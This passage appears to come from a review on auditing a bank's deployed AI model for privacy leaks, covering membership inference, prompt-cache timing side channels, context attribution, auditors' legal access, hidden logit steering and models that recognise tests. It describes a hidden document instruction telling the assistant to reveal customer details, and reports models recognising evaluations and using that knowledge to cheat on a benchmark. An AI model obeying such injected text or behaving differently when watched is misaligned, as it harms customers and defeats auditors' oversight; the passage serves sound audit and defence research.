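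*FiMMIA* (2025) applies the same check to newer benchmarks. It trains a simple classifier on features of the texts or images alone, without using the model under test. If the examples the model trained on differ from the others in no other way, the classifier should have an AUC of about 0.5. Most of the benchmarks tested, which included work by Hallinan and colleagues, failed badly.

Earlier results may be due in large part to this flaw. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) summarises studies that drew the training and outside documents from the same distribution. Every membership test they evaluated did no better than chance. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides two benchmarks for measuring the effect, one that matches the two groups on text quality, date range and wording, and one that deliberately leaves them unmatched.

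The bank would be making a mistake if it compared suspected training letters from 2022 with letters from 2026, because the later letters might mention a new app or fee. Letters that the bank had set aside at random before training would make a much better comparison, but an outsider can't create such a group afterwards.

Testing a whole collection of documents, known as dataset inference, is easier than testing one letter. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with equal spread, an AUC of 0.55 means that the averages differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. A difference that small is almost useless for testing a single letter, but with 1,000 independent letters in each group, it is about four standard errors from zero. A slight difference in style between the groups would be just as detectable in a sample that large, so the groups have to match even more closely.

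The bank could also plant a canary, an invented secret that it adds to the training data and tests for later. Suppose it picks one code at random from a list of 1,000 and puts it in a training letter. If the model learned nothing about the code, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that code as the most likely, so the bank knows the test's false-positive rate in advance. Abdelghafar and colleagues object that canaries require changing the training data and measure leakage only for the planted secrets. The auditor would learn little from a canary about Lakshmi's letter.

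### Which words bring a passage back?

Once a prompt has produced a memorised passage, feature attribution can help show which parts of the prompt were responsible. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) altered tokens in a prefix and measured how much the continuation changed. Altering a few distinctive tokens early in the prefix could often corrupt the whole continuation, although memorised passages were harder to corrupt than non-memorised ones.

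This kind of attribution works through an API. If a 50-token prefix makes the assistant output part of Lakshmi's letter, the auditor can replace one token at a time and measure how much of the letter still appears, to find which tokens trigger the leak. The leak would be more serious if the trigger were an ordinary phrase about a late fee, which any customer might type, than if it were Lakshmi's account number, which only someone who already has it could use.

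The auditor should replace tokens together as well as one at a time. The account number and the date of the letter may each be enough to make the model reproduce the passage, in which case replacing only one of them would not stop it.

Stoehr and colleagues also used gradients to find where a model stores memorised paragraphs. Gradients with respect to the model's weights were larger in the lower layers for memorised paragraphs than for other paragraphs. They could make the model forget a memorised paragraph by retraining only the weights with large gradients. They also found an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer) that focused mainly on rare tokens and seemed especially involved in memorisation. These findings could help a developer remove Lakshmi's letter from the model.

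### Could an explanation leak training data?

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention patterns reveal if a text was in the training data. For each text, the researchers recorded how strongly every token attended to every other token, in every head and layer. They measured how these patterns changed from one layer to the next, and how removing tokens, replacing tokens or adding an unrelated passage at the start changed them. Then they trained a small classifier to tell training texts from other texts.

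On short WikiMIA passages, the classifier identified 87.9% of those that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had been trained on, at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.996. These figures probably overstate how well it detects training data, because it was trained on labelled examples from both of WikiMIA's periods and may have learned to recognise the period from the attention patterns.

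The better version of the method scored lower on MIMIR, another benchmark, with an average AUC of 0.83 to 0.87. Its AUC was at least 0.99 for GitHub code but only 0.66 to 0.71 for general web text. Even the simplest probability-based test reached 0.86 to 0.88 on the GitHub code, which suggests that the code used in training and the code left out may differ in ways unrelated to training.

It is also unclear why the method works. Zaree and colleagues state in one place that altering a text shifts the model's attention more if the text was in the training data, and in another that it shifts attention less. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, but the contradiction makes it harder to tell whether the difference comes from memorisation.

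Zaree and colleagues warn that attention, which people often use to interpret models, can increase privacy risks. If the bank published detailed attention maps to explain its assistant's answers, outsiders would get information that they couldn't otherwise get without the weights. But the attack used complete attention patterns from all layers. A chart that highlights five words in a customer's message reveals far less, and this experiment doesn't show that such a chart would leak anything.

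Publishing exact attribution scores could be riskier. If the method is complete and the output is a log-probability, an outsider who knows the baseline value can add the scores to it and recover the log-probability, even if the API withholds it. Many membership tests rely on such values. The bank could reduce the risk by rounding the scores or publishing only the order of the top few words, though it should test whether that is enough.

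### Tracing a leak to a training example

Training-data attribution is used to identify which training document a leaked phone number came from, which the prompt and attention patterns don't show. The most direct method is to remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the leak disappears, but doing this for every document would take far too much computation.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It asks how the model's loss on the leaked text (a measure of how poorly the model predicts it) would change if a training example *z* had slightly more or less weight. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, start from this standard formula:

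*influence = ∇L(leak) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

The two gradients show how changes in the weights would affect the loss on the leaked text and on the training example *z*. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* probably helped the model learn the leaked text. Because *H* is enormous for a language model, researchers sometimes leave it out and take the dot product of the gradients.

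The formula tends to rank the wrong documents highest because larger gradients can produce higher scores. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for the leaked phone number is (1, 0). Lakshmi's letter has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), which gives an influence of 0.9 without *H*. An unrelated letter with an unusual string of symbols has the gradient (5, 40), which gives 5. The unrelated letter scores higher even though its gradient points in a very different direction from the phone number's. Dividing each score by the lengths of both gradients corrects this, giving 0.99 for Lakshmi's letter and 0.12 for the other.

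Liu and Yang found that an existing method that adjusts each example as a whole didn't trace private data well enough. Their version reduces the weight of individual tokens with large gradients. They tested it on GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 models, using examples whose correct source they knew. When the leaked text was identical to the training text, tracing accuracy improved by 21% to 74% over the best earlier method. When the model had to infer the private fact from differently worded text, accuracy improved by 3% to 46%.

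The bank could use this method to trace a leak to the letter it came from and remove that letter before the next training run. But the method only works on a known leak, so it can't find leaks that nobody has noticed.

A developer can look for such problems during training. Abdelghafar and colleagues propose a score called gradient uniqueness, which measures how far an example's gradient differs from those of other examples. If most letters push the weights one way and Lakshmi's pushes them the other way, her letter gets a high score. They prove that the scores, added up over training, give an upper bound on how much information the finished model can contain about whether an example was in the training data. In their experiments, the score strongly predicted which sequences an attacker could extract.

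This addresses a weakness of extraction tests, since the failure of one attack doesn't show that another would fail. But the proof covers a simple form of training, and the practical version compares each example only with others in the same batch. The bank could use the scores to decide which letters to remove or test first, but it has to compute them while training the model. An auditor who arrives after the assistant is in service would have to rely on whatever records the bank kept.

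## What can each approach reveal about leaks of users' prompts and documents?

The assistant can expose what a customer typed even if the bank never trained the model on it. Suppose Lakshmi pastes a medical letter into the chat to explain a late payment. The software that serves the model may keep traces of her message that another customer can detect, or the model may repeat her details in an answer to someone else. Black-box probing can find both kinds of leak if the auditor measures the right thing. Feature attribution can help only with the second kind, and only after someone has noticed the leaked details in an answer.

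### Why a stored prompt gets a faster answer

A model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. At each layer, it computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which other tokens use when they attend to it. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind virtually all chat models, a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the keys and values for the start of a prompt don't depend on what follows. A prompt cache stores these keys and values. When another prompt starts with the same tokens, the model reuses them and writes its first token sooner.

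When all users share the cache, a customer can learn from a fast answer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. She learns nothing new if the cache holds only her own prompts.

### Timing 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services had this problem, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker. To produce a cache hit, the victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time to the first token. To produce a cache miss, the attacker's account sent fresh random letters. Two random prompts have almost no chance of sharing a long opening, so other customers' traffic couldn't cause a false match.

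Without a shared cache, the two procedures should give the same distribution of response times. The researchers collected 250 times from each, in random order, and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the statistic

*D = maxₜ [ F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) ]*

*F(t)* is the share of responses that arrived within time *t*. If 80% of the attempted hits arrive within 0.4 seconds but only 30% of the misses do, *D* is at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, and lowered that threshold further when they ran several tests. With 250 response times from each procedure, *D* has to reach about 0.28, a gap of 28 percentage points, to meet the 10⁻⁸ threshold. Such a strict threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but the test would miss a leak that affects only a few requests.

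The tests checked for caching first within one user's account, then between users in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated users. In September and early October 2024, they detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache across all users of at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, that model was text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into vectors. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. Both companies' documentation described this arrangement, which is good evidence that the test works.

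A negative timing result is less reliable than a positive one. DeepSeek's response times showed no significant difference between cache hits and misses, even though the cached-token counts in its responses confirmed that the researchers had produced hits. An auditor who relied on timing alone would have missed the cache.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding service before the paper came out. The list of seven describes the providers as they were in 2024, so an auditor would have to repeat the test to learn what a provider does now. Even the most demanding version cost less than $9 per test on the chat models.

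### What a fast answer gives away

A cache hit only confirms a guess about the start of someone's prompt. To recover the prompt itself, an attacker could in principle try every possible next token and keep the one that gets a faster answer. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work because one extra cached token changed the response time too little to detect reliably, and each attempt could put the attacker's own guess into the cache, which would spoil any repeat measurement. Detection also fell towards chance as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens. They warn that the attack may be easier against a known template with blanks for personal information, because there are fewer possibilities to try.

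Gu and colleagues also concluded from the timing test that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder-only transformer, assuming it is a transformer at all. OpenAI had not published this. In an encoder, the other common design for embedding models, each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Changing the end of a prompt therefore changes the vectors computed for its beginning, so the server can't reuse them. OpenAI's model answered faster when only the first 95% of the prompt matched an earlier one, and it returned a different embedding when the ending changed, so the server wasn't returning a stored result.

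### When a gateway pools its customers

A provider that keeps a separate cache for each organisation may still share one cache among people who reach it through the same intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this with OpenRouter, which by default sends its customers' requests to providers under its own credentials, so they all appear to come from one organisation. Between November and December 2025, Fahey compared three routes: direct access, OpenRouter's default mode, and OpenRouter with each user supplying their own provider key. The table shows whether one account could hit a cache that another account had filled.

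| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter, default mode | OpenRouter, users' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Not detected | Yes, in 100% of requests, according to cached-token counts | Not detected |
| Fireworks | Not detected | Yes, from response times (*p* ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | Not detected |
| OpenAI | Not detected | Yes, in 4.8% of requests, according to cached-token counts | Not detected |

The pattern points to the shared credentials as the cause. The evidence is strongest for Groq and Fireworks. OpenAI's 4.8% is below Fahey's threshold of cached-token reports in more than half of requests. But the prompts were random letters, so even a few hits across accounts are hard to explain without some sharing. Timing measurements were unlikely to reveal a leak this small, because if 4.8% of requests hit the cache, the expected gap between the two sets of times is at most 4.8 percentage points.

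The timing data have other problems. When one Groq account reused its own cache through direct access, hits took longer on average than misses (0.77 seconds against 0.46), although the token counts confirmed that the cache was working. The paper's text also gives p-values of 0.13 to 0.69 for direct access across accounts, while its results table gives 0.0083 for Groq. None of these p-values is close to the 10⁻⁸ threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. Fahey tested only one model per provider.

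Fahey also overstates what an attacker could do by crediting Gu and colleagues with showing that someone can reconstruct cached prompts token by token. The experiments support only the narrower claim that one OpenRouter customer could learn that another had recently sent a prompt with a particular opening. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after he gave it access.

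The bank could create the same problem if it rents its model, because its software probably sends every customer's messages under the bank's own account. A cache limited to one organisation would then still cover all the bank's customers. Putting each customer's account record before her message offers some protection, because Emily's prompt stops matching Lakshmi's at the record and nothing after it can produce a hit. If uploaded documents came first, Emily could upload a document she suspected Lakshmi of having sent and time the answer to check.

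Feature attribution can't reveal this kind of leak because it divides the credit for an answer among the words of the prompt that produced it, and Lakshmi's message isn't part of Emily's prompt. Reusing a cache can alter the output slightly, as Gu and colleagues saw in the last decimal places of OpenAI's embeddings, but attribution would still assign that change to Emily's words. A probe can reveal the leak only if the auditor records response times or cached-token counts, not just the text of the answers.

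### A private detail in an answer

Suppose the assistant answers Emily's question with Lakshmi's phone number. An auditor can search for such leaks by opening two test accounts, storing an invented ten-digit code in one account's documents, and asking for it in many ways from the other. The model has almost no chance of guessing the code, so a single appearance would be nearly conclusive evidence of a leak. If the code never appears, the auditor can only put an upper limit on the leak rate.

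The simplest way to locate the source of a leak is to remove a document and repeat the question. If the leaked number appears in 45 of 50 answers when Lakshmi's complaint letter is in the prompt and in none of 50 without it, the leak depends on the letter. The bank can run this test because it controls the document store, but an outsider usually can't.

Testing each document separately becomes expensive when the software has retrieved dozens of passages. Context attribution, which is feature attribution with passages or sentences as the features, can narrow the search. *ContextCite*, the 2024 method that removes random parts of the source text, fits this formula:

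*log[ p/(1 − p) ] ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ*

Here *p* is the probability of the statement being investigated, *vᵢ* is 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if not, and *wᵢ* is the passage's score. The auditor can choose the phone number alone as the statement, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the scores. If the letter raises the number's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 regardless of which other passages are present, its score is 6.8. The fitting procedure also pushes most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few passages. In one example, this let the researchers score 98 sentences with only 32 altered versions of the text.

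Context attribution can also find the passage that made the assistant disclose the number, which may not be the passage that contains it. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a document, telling the assistant to reveal customers' details. In tests with two kinds of hidden instruction, *ContextCite* ranked the instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time.

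The method needs probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. Models available only through an API typically don't provide these, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). The auditor can instead count how often the number appears in sampled answers, or use a method designed for text-only access.

Text-only methods have had modest results so far. Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts, and used their trained network to select the facts behind a particular sentence. They then had the models write new biographies from only the selected facts or only the others, and scored how well each biography supported the sentence. The support scores were 0.62 with the selected facts and 0.51 with the others for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.80 and 0.57 for Gemma-2-9B. A text-only version of LIME separated the two conditions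 slightly better, but used up to 1,000 queries per prompt. Rezaee and colleagues point out that models can write plausible text from memory without the relevant facts. Their score also does not account for biographies that neither support nor contradict the sentence, so values near 0.5 are hard to interpret.

### When the detail appears more than once

Lakshmi's number could be in her letter, the notes of a phone call and her account record. Occlusion can miss all three sources because removing one may change nothing. *ContextCite* handles copies better because it removes many passages at once, but its scores still shrink as the number of copies grows. If it keeps each passage half the time, a given copy matters only when all the others are missing. With two copies, each gets about half the score that a single copy would get. With five, each gets about a sixteenth, and the procedure that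 pushes small scores to zero may remove them. The auditor should treat all the copies of her number as one feature, as with the copies of a customer's name.

Tests of attribution methods can underestimate how often copied facts cause attribution to fail. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a filter that hides each part of a page in turn, picks the part whose removal makes the answer least predictable, and discards ambiguous cases. The filter kept 78 of 115 questions (68%) when the fact had no copy, but only 11 of 30 (37%) when it had one. A benchmark built with such a filter would include too few of the cases where attribution is most likely to fail.

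### When the model already knows the detail

If the bank also fine-tuned its assistant on old letters, the model may be able to output Lakshmi's number without being given any document. The passage containing the number could then get a low score, because removing it doesn't stop the leak. A low score could also mean that the passage is irrelevant.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measured the effect by fine-tuning three open models on cybersecurity texts, then mixing passages from those texts with passages the models hadn't seen during fine-tuning. It tested *ContextCite* and three other methods: AttriBoT, a faster approximation of removing one passage at a time; TracLLM, which searches long inputs for influential passages; and TokenShapley, which scores individual tokens using the model's internal state. Scores from the first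 three fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. Every method also ranked the passages differently after fine-tuning, with agreement between the original and fine-tuned models of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

The researchers then used the scores to guess which passages the model had trained on. Half of them were, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best result was 52%. The test was somewhat unfair, because none of the methods was designed for this task and the researchers had to invent rules for turning scores into guesses. Still, the bank shouldn't use such scores to decide whether a leak came from its document store or from training.

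### Changing the detail instead of removing it

The bank needs to know whether the leak came from the documents or the model's weights, because deleting a document won't fix a leak from the weights. A better test is to replace Lakshmi's number with an invented one everywhere in the documents and ask again. The assistant is using the documents if it gives the invented number, and its weights if it gives the real one.

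In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this test on six open models that answered factual questions from retrieved passages. Among the answers with a clear result, the share that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share also depended on the size of the change. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. The bank should therefore choose a realistic phone number.

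An audit that alters a value in a document should change every copy of it. In an early version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent use of memory. A model may also notice the change. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave the altered value but also stated the original and objected to the source in about a quarter of its records.

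A citation in the assistant's answer is poor evidence of where a detail came from. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory cited a passage, about the same share as among answers that used the passages. A separate model that checked whether the passages supported each answer did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory.

Attribution was only slightly more useful here. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67 for telling whether a word came from memory or from the documents. The best approach compared the word's probability with and without all the passages, and averaged about 0.79. Abbas and colleagues consider even that too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model had memorized rather than what it used to produce the word. These experiments used public facts, which are likely to appear many times in training data.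 A private phone number is less likely to be in the weights unless the bank put it there, so the share of leaks that come from memory could be quite different for private data.

### Traits that a customer never stated

A model can also infer private facts that appear in no document. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this on posts by real Reddit users. In one of their examples, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The models guessed traits such as location, income and sex, and the best result was about 85% accuracy on the first guess. Common tools for anonymising text did not prevent this.

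An auditor can run the same kind of probe on the bank's assistant. She needs messages from people who have agreed to the test and whose traits she knows, and she asks the model to guess those traits. She should compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always guessing the most common answer. If 70% of the customers in her sample live in one city, a model could name the right city 70% of the time without using their messages. Even if the assistant refuses to guess, it may still use the trait in its answers. To check, she would have to change the clue in the message and see whether the customer gets different help, as in the audits of bias.

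Attribution can suggest which words gave the trait away. If replacing "hook turn" with "right turn" sharply lowers the probability of "Melbourne", "hook turn" was probably an important clue. But a long message may also mention a football club, a tram route and the weather, any of which could be enough to guess the city, so removing the highest-scoring phrase might protect the customer very little. In later work on anonymisation, Staab's group had a model guess the traits and explain its clues, rewrote the text to hide them, and had the model guess again. Repeating the guess shows whether other clues remain, which a single set of attribution scores doesn't.

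## What access do auditors get, and does it show the system that people use?

Most outside auditors can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough, and rules adopted in 2026 could give some auditors much deeper access. But even an auditor who has a model's weights may not see the service that customers use, because the provider may answer customers with a different model, or other software may change what the model writes.

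### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone don't reveal enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. She also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the bank's assistant refuses to discuss a fee, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter replaced its answer. A developer who knows the test cases can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault.

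An auditor who has the weights could use gradients to search for harmful inputs, alter activations directly, or retrain the model to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

One of their examples is a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. Queries can reveal cases of this but can't rule it out. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. The argument is reasonable, but this test would rarely help with the bank's assistant, because a classifier could almost certainly detect the customer's name in the activations whether or not the name affected the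 answer.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need to be able to query the finished model, whatever other access they get. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so an auditor can't tell from any one of these how the deployed model behaves. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. An auditor who saw that setting might have questioned it early, but she would have had to test the feed itself to learn what people were seeing.

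Auditors can also query a system without the company having to reveal trade secrets, and they can try situations that haven't come up yet. The same test still works after the developer changes the architecture.

Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't always enough. They suggest that auditors first state a hypothesis and then work out what evidence would test it. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and mainly concerns how often a tool selects people from different groups. An auditor can estimate those rates by sampling, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access.

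The two papers therefore disagree less than the first one's title suggests. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training pipeline, partly because nobody could tailor a standard audit to every system. Casper and colleagues think audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access.

Later evidence partly supports each side. In tests with planted behaviours, gradients helped a little, but most other white-box tools did no better than well-designed queries. Casper and colleagues also say that black-box attributions are often misleading and that gradients give auditors better tools. But the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers Integrated Gradients as well as SHAP, so access to the weights doesn't make attribution scores a safe basis for predictions.

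The case for white-box access is stronger for tests of memorisation, because a tester with the weights can compute the probability the model assigns to a passage that the live service might refuse to print. The weights don't help a tester find a leak through a shared cache, because the fault is in the serving software.

### What the law lets auditors ask for

*Article 92* of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as one that a bank might build an assistant on. The Commission can do this when the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Independent experts may carry out the evaluation. A request for access must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for failing to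 provide access.

An implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, gives more detail about access. The official text on EUR-Lex lists APIs, internal access, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. With the weights, the Commission's experts could compute gradient-based attributions. With the infrastructure, they might also be able to check which model and settings customers get. The draft had also mentioned access to "inspect and modify", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. That could cover experiments that edit activations, but draft wording doesn't give anyone a right to such access.

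The Commission has to request access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so it may not always ask for the weights. The rules cover the general-purpose model and its provider, so they may not include the bank's own system prompt or document store.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

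The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the Act, such as publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit does not cover unequal treatment of bank customers.

The developer has to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary". These may be mostly documents, since the clause mentions neither queries nor weights. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. Casper and colleagues call for similar disclosure, because readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

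Local Law 144 is closer to the bank's problem, although it covers hiring. Audits under the law normally use records of past decisions. The auditor may use test inputs only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result.

| Rule | What the auditor examines | Access | Gradient-based attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | A general-purpose model | APIs, source code, weights or hosting infrastructure, if the Commission requests them | Possible with the weights |
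| Illinois Act, from 2028 | A developer's compliance with its safety duties | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Not mentioned |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A hiring tool | Past decisions, sometimes test inputs | Not possible with this access alone |

A developer can allow white-box tests without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which the auditor runs calculations on the developer's servers. The auditor could develop code on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. The developer could also let the auditor work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. An interface would need limits, because someone could reconstruct the model from some internal quantities, such as the products of weights and activations.

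### Another model under the same name

If the bank rents its model, it has to trust the provider to run the one it pays for. Liu (2026) points out in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that a provider has an incentive to advertise a strong model and serve a cheaper one. If the cheaper model handles a customer's questions well, the customer can't detect the switch from the answers alone. The study tests a safeguard on open models and doesn't measure whether any commercial provider makes such switches.

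If a provider serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises, an auditor who studies the advertised model's weights learns nothing about the model people use. Querying the service works better, as long as the provider can't recognise the auditor. Otherwise, it could send the auditor's requests to the advertised model and everyone else's to the cheaper one. An existing check called SVIP has this weakness because the verifier asks for proof only after the provider has answered.

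In Liu's protocol, the provider must commit to its evidence before the verifier chooses which tokens to check. At each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features from a sparse autoencoder. It combines these records into a short code that would change if any record did, and sends the code with the answer. The verifier then picks tokens at random, asks for their records, checks them against the code, and compares the features with reference values for the advertised model.

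In tests on three open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the protocol rejected all 17 kinds of substitute. For the smallest model, Liu set the threshold at the highest score from 112 honest runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 2.6%, which is too high to accuse a provider over a single answer.

A provider could still run the advertised model in the background just to produce the records, but in Liu's test this took 97% as long as serving it honestly, so the provider would gain little. The bank's auditor couldn't use the protocol on her own, because the provider has to take part and there has to be a public sparse autoencoder for the advertised model.

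### Instructions and steering added at run time

Even an audit of the deployed weights can misrepresent the system people use if other software changes the answers. Besides adding a system prompt or retrieved documents, a company can edit activations while the model runs, or add numbers to the logits before the decoder picks a token. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that outputs alone can't show whether a tendency comes from the weights or from such an addition to the logits.

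Suppose the next word will be either the name of the bank's own credit card, with probability 0.4, or the name of a rival's card, with probability 0.6. The bank wants to reverse those figures. For each name, it adds log(*Q*/*P*) to the logit, where *P* is the model's probability and *Q* is the one the bank wants. That means adding log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 for its own card and log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.405 for the rival's. Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by the exponential of that number, so the new probabilities are

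*0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.667 ≈ 0.4*

A different model that recommends the bank's card 60% of the time with nothing added would give the same answers, so an auditor could not tell the two systems apart with any number of queries. The calculation works for any probabilities the bank might want because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability to start with.

Camargo's conceptual argument shows that hidden steering is technically possible, but Camargo says it isn't evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers. Imitating another model exactly would also be hard, because the software would need the right adjustment for every possible context. A cruder rule, such as a fixed bonus for the card's name, might reveal the steering by making the card appear in answers about mortgages.

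Attribution through an API has the same limit as probing because it uses the same outputs. It might show that the words "credit card" lead to the recommendation, but not whether the weights or the added software cause this. Attribution from the weights alone could be more misleading. If the bank adjusts the logits afterwards, the gradients would describe an unadjusted model that recommends the rival's card.

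The customer gets the same recommendation either way, and black-box probing measures it correctly. The source matters to whoever has to fix the fault or decide who is responsible. An auditor who can run a reference copy of the model could compare it with the live service. One measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

*½ (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.2*

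This shows that the two systems differ, but an update to the weights could cause the same difference. Camargo suggests that services provide signed records that identify the weights, steering rules, sampling settings and serving code in use. The auditor could then check that the system she reviewed is the one customers use. Someone would still have to judge whether the steering rules are fair.

### Models that recognise a test

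Black-box audits may not show how a system would behave in practice, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour is therefore too strong. Their own list of problems for future work includes ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it probably came from a test suite. A transcript's score was the share of answers that classified it as a test.

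The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Model size may explain some of the rise in Anthropic's family, because Haiku is its line of small models.

The mix of transcripts may also have made the task easier. Sessions in which the model worked as an agent made up 44% of the transcripts from real use but only 24% of those from tests. Labelling every agent session as real and every other session as a test would give an AUC of about 0.60. The models did far better than that, so the mix can't explain most of the result.

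Li and colleagues found another source of error in the transcripts from real use. Six models each rated how much conversations from all six looked like tests, and every model gave Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the lowest scores. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Studies that mix transcripts from several companies can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

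These figures measure what models can do when asked. They don't show whether a model thinks about tests unprompted, or whether it behaves differently when it does. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound on awareness, assuming that the models answer honestly. In a 2025 Apollo Research study that they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned unprompted about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs that tested for scheming.

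The bank's auditor can reduce the risk that the assistant recognises her test by making her prompts look like ordinary messages. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models nearly identical applications side by side, the models usually described the request as a fairness test. If the assistant recognised such a test and treated Emily and Lakshmi alike because of it, the gap the auditor wanted to measure would disappear. She would do better to take real conversations, with permission, change the names and send each version separately from an ordinary customer account.

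In a related technique that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, the model under test rewrites the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model affected the scores even after as many as nine messages had been rewritten. These traces should matter less at the bank if the assistant under test also wrote the original replies.

### What developers can check from inside

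Developers can study test recognition with internal methods or behavioural ones, such as counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its system card (a developer's report on a model's testing) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over training. Li and colleagues also cite a March 2026 Anthropic post about Claude Opus 4.6 and a web-browsing benchmark as an example of models using their knowledge that a task is a test to cheat.

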